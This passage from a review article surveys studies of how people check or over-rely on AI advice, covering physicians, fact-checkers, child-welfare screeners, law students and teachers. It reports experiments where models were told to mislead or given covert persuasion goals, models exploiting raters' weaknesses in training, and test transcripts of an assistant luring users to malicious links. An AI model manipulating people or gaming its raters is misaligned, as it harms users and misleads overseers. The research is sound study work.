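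The researchers also attribute the effect to merely having access to AI, but participants without money at stake asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, so most of the effect may have come from reading an answer. Either way, the AI's answers removed the doubt that would have led many people to decline, and someone who wanted to mislead them could exploit that.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

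*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians kept trusting wrong AI advice even when patients' outcomes contradicted it. In its two experiments with 223 physicians, an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment. These are apparently the same experiments that Digital Health Insights reported.

A physician can rarely detect this kind of error from a single patient, because a patient labelled "high sensitivity" who doesn't recover can be treated as an exception. To find out whether the labels predict recovery, the physician has to compare recovery rates across many patients. For example, if 12 of 20 high-sensitivity patients recover and so do 12 of 20 low-sensitivity patients, the label is useless for predicting recovery.

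Keeping such a tally is hard for someone who already expects the groups to differ. A recovery in the high-sensitivity group seems to confirm the label and may be easier to remember.

The quiz takers who became warier of Claude had an easier task because they were sure of the right answer to a particular question, so one wrong argument was enough to make them suspicious. Vinas and colleagues note that health professionals are expected to override a system's errors when they have the critical information. The physicians in their study had that information, but it was spread over many patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will learn from experience which advice to distrust, even when the tool isn't designed to hide its mistakes.

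### How closely the experiments resemble real systems

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to mislead people. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, points out that the neurocritical-care preprint used simulated cases and intentional steering. The preprint shows that an LLM can lead physicians into harmful decisions, but not that the tools they use every day do so.

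Commercial influence could affect advice without anyone telling a model to deceive. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* describes how researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, placing a clearly labelled drug advertisement before some of the clinical cases. The models recommended the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. In a subset of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

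The advertisements generally did not sway the models when the advertised drug was inferior or lacked supporting evidence. They mostly shifted choices between acceptable treatments, which is much less serious than steering a physician towards a harmful one. Such shifts are also harder to detect, because a reviewer checking whether each recommendation is medically appropriate would find nothing wrong. The researchers did not test whether the altered recommendations changed what doctors prescribed.

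An AI can also pursue a hidden goal without being told to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told the model to manipulate participants. In the other, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

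How often the model used manipulative methods did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so a developer can't judge a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases alone. The results also differed between countries and between questions about health, finance and public policy, so a finding about quiz takers or fitness trackers may not apply in a hospital.

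The experiments also include far more steering than a hospital would likely encounter. Suppose someone steers one in every 1,000 decisions, and each steered decision is 47 percentage points more likely to be harmful, as in the preprint. A hospital that makes 100,000 such decisions a year would make 47 more harmful ones. Its overall rate of harmful decisions would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice in an average.

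Other differences between the experiments and ordinary use could make the real effect larger or smaller. Physicians in a hospital can consult colleagues, and a pharmacist or nurse may question a dangerous order. But physicians have less time for each decision than an experiment may allow, and they may have used the tool for months without seeing it fail. Quiz takers expected that their partner might mislead them, whereas most people who consult a medical chatbot probably don't expect to be misled.

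Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured changes of belief and small commitments, including financial ones. It is harder to establish whether people would be as easy to steer when their health or savings were at risk, and researchers can't find out by deceiving doctors about real patients. People might check the advice more carefully, as Marcoccia's participants did when they had money at stake, but how people act with a few cents at stake is a poor guide to how a physician behaves when a patient's life depends on the answer.

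## Fact-checkers verifying AI-written text

Companies that build LLMs pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. The companies use these judgments to train new models, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. If raters approve false answers that sound right, training rewards the model for producing more of them.

Fact-checking AI-written text gets harder as models answer harder questions. Checking one sentence about an obscure drug interaction can take a long search, so developers would like to give raters an AI assistant that does some of the searching. Raters can rely on this decision aid too much or too little.

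A developer could also leave the judging entirely to an AI, but the AI rater may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, and a model in training may learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses. People make different mistakes, which is useful only if someone can find the cases where the people are right and the AI is wrong.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried to find those cases. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences that Google's LLM, Gemini, had written in reply to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. Then 475 people recruited online judged the sentences. They could use the web but had no AI assistant.

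An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

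The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. Taking the majority view of the people who judged each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The first row below can be calculated from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI | Majority of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
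| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI and the raters both did worse on the 280 uncertain sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and the raters' by only about 11. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest corrected a net 30 sentences and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which was higher than either achieved alone (complementary performance).

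The raters achieved this without seeing any advice, so they could not over-rely on it. The method depends on the AI's confidence predicting its accuracy, and on people being more accurate than the AI where its confidence is low. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### What the assistant showed

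The next question was whether the AI could help people with the very sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results**: the AI's queries and the short extracts they returned.
- **Evidence**: the quotations the AI had selected, copied word for word from web pages and shown along with the search results.
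- **Reasoning**: the AI's account of what the evidence implied for each claim.
- **Verdict**: accurate or inaccurate.
- **Confidence**: a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. A further group worked unaided. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the reported overall scores and statistical results.

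| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 72% | about 63% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | about 80% | about 63% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
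| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | about 68% | about 60% |

The two displays that showed the most information helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. When raters saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. At those rates, the AI has to be right more than about 53% of the time for the display to improve accuracy overall. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the display raised overall accuracy by 2.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

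Showing raters evidence without a verdict raised their accuracy by about 9 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters, and perhaps slightly better. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

In the table, adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence raised raters' accuracy by about 6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 18 when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same on other sentences, the fuller display would be better only where the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Some fuller displays did beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI was also more accurate than the assisted raters on those sentences, so the developer would have done better to use its verdict without asking raters.

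### Why the verdict did harm and the evidence did not

Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict, had the same quotations as raters who saw only quotations, yet they did far worse when the AI was wrong. They could finish the task by copying the verdict, while the other raters had to read the quotations and decide whether they supported the sentence.

The AI's reasoning may have made matters worse by explaining the quotations to raters. A rater who reads that two sources confirm a claim has to doubt that explanation before going back to check the quotations. The physicians were in a similar position, and they followed wrong LLM answers far more often when the answers had citations.

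When the AI was wrong, showing raters only its verdict did not significantly lower their accuracy, but adding either its reasoning or a confidence score did. The estimated drops in accuracy are too similar to show that the added information caused the difference, but nothing suggests that showing confidence scores protected raters from the AI's errors.

The assistant's confidence was low on all 280 sentences, and people were repeatedly warned that it could be misleading. But the confidence was almost the same for every sentence, so people could not use it to pick out the wrong verdicts, any more than they could use ChatGPT's general record in Qazi's traffic-light trial. Confidence was more useful to the researchers, who had the full range from 50% to 100% and used it to choose which sentences people would judge.

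Raters who saw two opposing outputs were not significantly misled, but they were not helped either. Jain and colleagues point out that these raters had twice as much to read as with the next longest form of help, and may have ignored the text. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

Evidence alone has an advantage in this comparison that it might not have elsewhere. For the raters who saw only evidence, "AI wrong" means that the AI's hidden verdict was wrong, and as the researchers note, the evidence behind a wrong verdict can still be useful. Suppose a sentence says a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a page saying that builders finished the bridge in 1932 and opened it the following spring. If the AI calls the sentence accurate, a rater who sees that verdict may agree, while a rater who sees only the quotation can notice that the year is wrong.

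The experiment therefore shows that people can often draw the right conclusion from evidence that the AI has misjudged. It doesn't show how well they would do if the evidence were false or someone had selected it to mislead them.

### Practice and the 91.3% total

In a further round, about six raters judged each uncertain sentence using search results and evidence, and the researchers took the majority view. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. In the last round, the researchers again compared unaided and assisted raters.

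| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first round | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, later round | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters, last round | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, last round | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output and confidence, last round | 88.9% |

Experience as well as evidence could explain the 2-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the two groups differed in both. The later round was open to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided raters reached 90.3% by the last round, so practice could account for about half of the rise. In that round, evidence added only 0.2 points, and its effect on the uncertain sentences was not significant.

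Individual unaided raters had improved on the uncertain sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%, so, like the dermatologist in the first section, they now had less to gain from advice and more to lose. They may also have learned to find the pages that the assistant would have shown them. Their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw the assistant's full output with its confidence. An assistant tested on newcomers could therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

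The first positive result for evidence alone may also have been partly due to chance. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group, and the result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would occur about 19% of the time. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it 68.9%, a difference that was not significant. The finding that evidence misleads people less than a verdict has stronger support, because an earlier experiment, described below, found the same pattern.

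Every form of assistance also made raters slower, and showing them only search results slowed them most. A developer who pays raters by the hour could spend the same money on more unaided raters, and the majority vote of several raters was considerably more accurate than one rater's judgment.

### The same approach on nine kinds of question

Fact-checking single sentences suits this division of labour unusually well, because the AI's confidence was informative and people did better where it was low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered science, puzzles, long stories, web searches, and transcripts where people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and the 420 people in the first experiment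 were online workers without specialist knowledge.

The researchers set aside one source on which the AI was almost perfect. On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Sending questions to people based on confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

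Human raters were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always sending each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. The AI's confidence was not a usable guide to which questions those were. Even on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7%, while the raters' majority answer scored 35.2%. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

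People also had the most to contribute on those transcripts. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was steering a conversation towards getting somebody's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Assigning transcripts to people or the AI by type of threat might work there, but the researchers saw the pattern only after looking at the answers and did not test a rule based on it.

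Xu and colleagues then gave 46 people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation.

| AI's main answer | Questions | People without the suggestions | People with the suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The 17.4-point gain was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point rise was not (95% confidence interval, −2.2 to 12.7 points). Participants adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI's main answer was right, and still did so 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Because they were poor at telling the two situations apart, it is surprising that the wrong answers did no measurable harm.

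The explanation is mostly that people working without the suggestions got only 19.3% of these questions right, so bad advice could not lower accuracy on the other four-fifths. Someone who swaps one wrong answer for another has accepted bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. In the DeepMind experiment, unaided raters were right on 61.4% of the sentences that the AI got wrong. If bad advice makes people give up half of their right answers, accuracy falls by about 31 percentage points from a baseline of 61.4% and by about 10 from 19.3%.

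The second suggestion probably helped too. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. The two groups averaged 24.6%, slightly above the unaided score.

The result is therefore not evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes. With the suggestions, participants scored 38.3% on all 122 questions, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI's main answer every time. The baseline may also reflect help from other AI tools, because the instructions allowed participants to consult them as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

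Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI divide each question into smaller ones and ask people only about those it was unsure of. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it failed on every suspicious transcript in the test. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The assisting AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the conversation, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that decides what people look at can still influence their judgment, even if its verdict is hidden.

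### When an explanation helps

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The study used tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that the two together could do better than either alone. Developers had hoped that explanations would solve over-reliance by helping people see when an AI's reasons were bad.

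Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same with ChatGPT. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some also saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Time per claim |
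|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1 minute |

Explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy. Accuracy with explanations was 8 points higher than with passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so explanations should do better overall only when ChatGPT is right on more than about 70% of claims. In this experiment it was right on 78%. Explanations also saved a minute and a half per claim, which is a benefit if mistakes do little harm.

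People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which claims needed more scrutiny. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT.

ChatGPT could argue for a false conclusion almost as readily as for a true one. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. When told to explain why this was false, ChatGPT counted proposals for future missions as visits and wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than people shown passages. Si and colleagues also found no advantage in combining explanations with passages.

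But explanations sometimes work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of accepting it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone. For instance, someone answering a question about a passage had to read the passage to check the AI's explanation.

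In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the AI's answer. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. Checking whether a marked route hits a wall takes much less effort than finding a route through a complicated maze, and a route that hits a wall is clearly wrong.

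Most of the evidence on fact-checking fits the account that an explanation reduces mistakes when it makes the AI's errors easier to spot, and otherwise mostly makes the answer more persuasive. ChatGPT's explanations were quick to read but no quicker to check, because people still needed the passages to find the errors. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, suggestions tended to help when they pointed people to the part of a long text where they could confirm the answer. Suggestions tended to mislead people on tedious puzzles, which a careful person could have solved alone but where copying the suggestion saved a lot of work.

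The effect of money is less settled. In the maze tasks, people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned more. Jain and colleagues offered their raters a bonus that doubled their pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. The results may differ because anyone willing to make the effort can check a route through a maze, whereas a rater can search carefully, find nothing decisive, and go back to the AI's verdict.

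## Officials and teachers who check AI recommendations

Rules that require human oversight of AI depend on people catching its mistakes, but in most experiments so far, people have failed to catch many of them. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a software fault showed them wrong risk scores, often making the decision that the correct score would have supported.

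### A fault in a child-welfare score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data to estimate how likely each child is to be the subject of another report and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. The estimates are converted to scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

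The fault was discovered some time after the launch. The tool's live database queries had been returning zeros for some facts, including parts of families' child-welfare history. The displayed score was usually close to the correct score, but sometimes far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, and excluded cases the county was legally required to investigate.

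The fault created a natural experiment, an accidental comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up. Cases with different correct scores could display the same score. Among cases displaying a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

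Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correct labels must have been higher, about 68% if a fifth of the labels were wrong. Below the highest range of scores, though, workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

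### Correcting a score without suspecting it

Workers had the reporter's account, which the model never used. They could also look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

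Workers could have done all this without noticing the fault. Suppose one in five reports involves a child in serious danger (odds of 1 to 4), and a worker investigates whenever the chance of danger is above 30%. A detailed, alarming account from the caller multiplies the odds of danger by eight, a high score multiplies them by three, and a low score divides them by three.

| What the worker has | Chance of danger with the correct high score | Chance with a faulty low score |
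|---|---|---|
| Score only | 43% | 8% |
| Score and an alarming account | 86% | 40% |

The database fault changes the decision when a worker has only the score. A worker who also has the caller's account investigates whether the score is right or wrong, and may never learn of the error. The account helps because the fault did not affect what the caller said. A printed summary drawn from the same faulty queries would have repeated the error and made it look better supported.

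The tool did not show the data behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that seeing those data might have helped workers spot the fault, but might also have led them to stop checking the original records.

### What the Allegheny data leave uncertain

The evidence is observational, because nobody assigned wrong scores at random. The fault mostly affected families with a history on record, since a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family without one. Their cases probably differed in other ways from cases that correctly displayed the same score. The comparison is good evidence that workers used information besides the score, but it cannot show which information mattered or whether anyone recognised an error.

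The 57% figure also doesn't rule out harm from wrong labels. Before they had the tool, workers investigated about 45% of all cases, and 58% of those that would have received a mandatory label. The label raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points if the wrongly labelled cases resembled average ones, but made little or no difference if they resembled the most serious ones.

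Among cases that deserved a mandatory label, the share that workers investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. This rise is hard to explain, because workers investigated about the same share of these cases whether the displayed score was high or low. If high displayed scores caused the rise, the rate should not have risen for cases with low displayed scores.

The way the researchers recalculated the scores may be part of the explanation. Records change as a case develops, for instance when a different adult becomes the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation uncovers facts that raise the recalculated score, it will look as though the tool originally scored the case too low and the worker recognized the mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the faulty queries did.

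A "correct" score is also only the score the model would have given with the right data, and it could still be wrong about the child. Investigators' findings are the best check on workers' judgment. Among investigations with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others, which suggests that workers chose well. There is no equivalent check on the cases they declined to investigate, so the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice cannot be calculated.

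### Law students reviewing default judgments

A default judgment is a court ruling against a party that did not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so a mistake in the creditor's paperwork may go unnoticed unless court staff, who have about four minutes per case, find it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys debts. In 4% of cases, they found major defects that should have prevented the judgment; in 10%, inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount; and in 32%, errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment.

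The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, it retrieves relevant pages from the case file, selects quotations or tables, and confirms that they appear there. It then writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") with a short explanation. Reviewers can open each cited page.

Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave some of them the assistant and analysed 204 reviews with it and 204 without it.

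| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
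| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 26%. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), used 217 reviews per group and reported a similar gain of 4.9 points. Both versions analyse the same experiment, so the similar gains show that the result holds when the set of cases changes, but they are not an independent replication.

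### Gains and losses behind the net effect

Worledge and colleagues report that students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations and gained more from right recommendations than they lost from wrong ones. They chart counts for each requirement but don't give overall rates. The published averages still put limits on the size of both effects.

The assistant was right about 92.7% of the time, so the net effect of 5.3 points equals 0.927G − 0.073L in the formula from the first section. Where the assistant was wrong, students who had it still got more than half of the requirements right. Even if students without it had got all of these requirements right, the loss on wrong advice (L) would be less than 50 points.

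| Assumed loss (L) | Implied gain (G) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.5 points | 61% |
| 30 points | 8.1 points | 79% |
| 50 points | 9.7 points | 84% |

Even with the largest possible loss, the assistant was more accurate than it needed to be to help.

But overall accuracy is a weak measure of this work, because most cases satisfy most requirements. Each group made 1,428 decisions, and the case failed the requirement in only 89 of them. Someone who marked every requirement "satisfied" would have been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as students with the assistant. The court had in effect done this by granting all 188 judgments.

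The published rates imply that students found 67 of the 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant, while their false objections to valid paperwork fell from about 145 to about 75. Debtors benefit from the eight extra defects found, but most of the measured improvement was fewer wrongful objections to creditors' claims. Six of the eight extra defects concerned a single requirement, that the request match the original complaint, and overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed.

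The students also differed from court staff in having a checklist, more than twice as long per case, and no experience of the job. The researchers' answer key was the majority vote of three trained law students, who did not always agree. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the citations after months of finding that they support the recommendation.

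### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The students could reject a wrong recommendation by finding the right page. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made checking even easier. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct.

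The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the mark came from a human colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave one mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

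| Suggested mark | Average error, human label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers' errors were 22% larger if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Qazi's trial with physicians lacked this comparison with a human adviser. The result fits automation bias in the strict sense, since the list of correct answers was on the screen. However, the extra error was less than a third of a point, and teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark were still well over a point off.

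The label made no significant difference when marks were lenient. The interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two groups in a test that combined them.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers made larger errors with lenient marks than with harsh ones, despite the lack of a label effect. They returned the inflated mark to its fair level, but their average error was nearly 2 points. No teachers graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of that error may have arisen because they were reluctant to give anybody 2 out of 10. Teachers might also reasonably think that some parts of an answer deserve more credit than others.

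The experiment was preregistered, but its public registration does not mention the split between harsh and lenient suggested marks, so the comparison between them is less secure than a preregistered one would be. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, planned to study 600 teachers in two groups and to measure how close each teacher's mark was to the first grader's. For harsh suggestions, this measure is nearly equivalent to distance from the fair mark.

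Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, which statistically accounts for 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so those who had kept the 5 had a reason to call the grader competent. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague, even when its mark was harsh.

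The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. However, some of the differences between these teachers and others were too uncertain to show that familiarity with technology makes people worse at checking it.

### What made it possible to catch errors

| | Child-welfare calls | Default judgments | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
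| Information besides the advice | Caller's account and county records | The case file, which the AI had also read | A list of correct and incorrect answers |
| Source of the errors | Faulty data behind a score | The AI's own mistakes | A mark chosen to be wrong |
| Cost of checking | Reading records, already part of the job | Opening a cited page | Counting five items |
| What it took to overrule the advice | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Selecting another answer | Entering another mark |
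| Consequences of a mistake | A real child or family | None | None |

Making AI advice easy to check helps, but the teachers' results show that it isn't enough. They had the easiest check, yet on average their marks were still at least about half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was. In court files, by contrast, the assistant helped most where someone would otherwise have to search many pages for a date or a sum that is easy to confirm once found. That fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of accepting. The teachers may have had little reason to make even a small effort, since the student was fictitious and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

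A reviewer can also use a citation more easily to confirm that something is in a file than to confirm that it is missing. If the assistant reports that no document supports the debtor's address, the reviewer may have to search the file to be sure.

The direction of an error mattered for both the county's call workers and the teachers, but in different ways. Call workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. The workflow encouraged this because workers needed approval to dismiss a case with a mandatory label, but not to investigate a low-scoring case. They may also have feared missing an abused child more than ordering a needless visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.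 People seem to question an error more readily when it leads to the outcome they would rather avoid, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

The effect of accountability is harder to assess. The Allegheny call workers made decisions about real children and answered to supervisors, while the law students and teachers faced no consequences. But the groups also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accountability. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who helped run the teacher experiment, told Dolan that oversight needs "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms". She may be right, but her experiment did not vary accountability. Among Mosier's pilots, added accountability made no significant difference.

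The most plausible explanation for the call workers' success is that they had a source of information that the model lacked. They had to deal with that information as part of handling the report. The students had only the file that the assistant had already read. They could use it to catch the assistant's misreadings, but a false document filed by a creditor could have misled both the student and the assistant.

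In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Separate information is therefore useful, but people can still combine it badly with AI advice.

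The teachers also had a kind of independent information, because the list of correct answers did not depend on the suggested mark. Unlike the call workers, they saw the suggestion from the start and did not have to work out their own mark first. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, which will test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

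## Pooled evidence on whether people can tell good advice from bad

The call workers, law students and teachers each used one tool on one kind of case, so their results may reflect the tool as much as the people. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled reduce this problem because they cover 1,229 people and several kinds of task. In four of the datasets, doctors diagnosed skin lesions or growths found during colonoscopy. In the other six, laypeople judged reviews, news headlines, videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

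### Gains and losses across ten datasets

The researchers reported how an alternative to AI advice, described below, compared with both advised and unaided people. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the effect of the advice itself. When the AI was right, the alternative was 15.91 percentage points more accurate than unaided people and 10.4 points more accurate than advised people, so advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was 17.19 points less accurate than unaided people and 11.89 points less accurate than advised people, so advice lowered accuracy by about 5.3 points.

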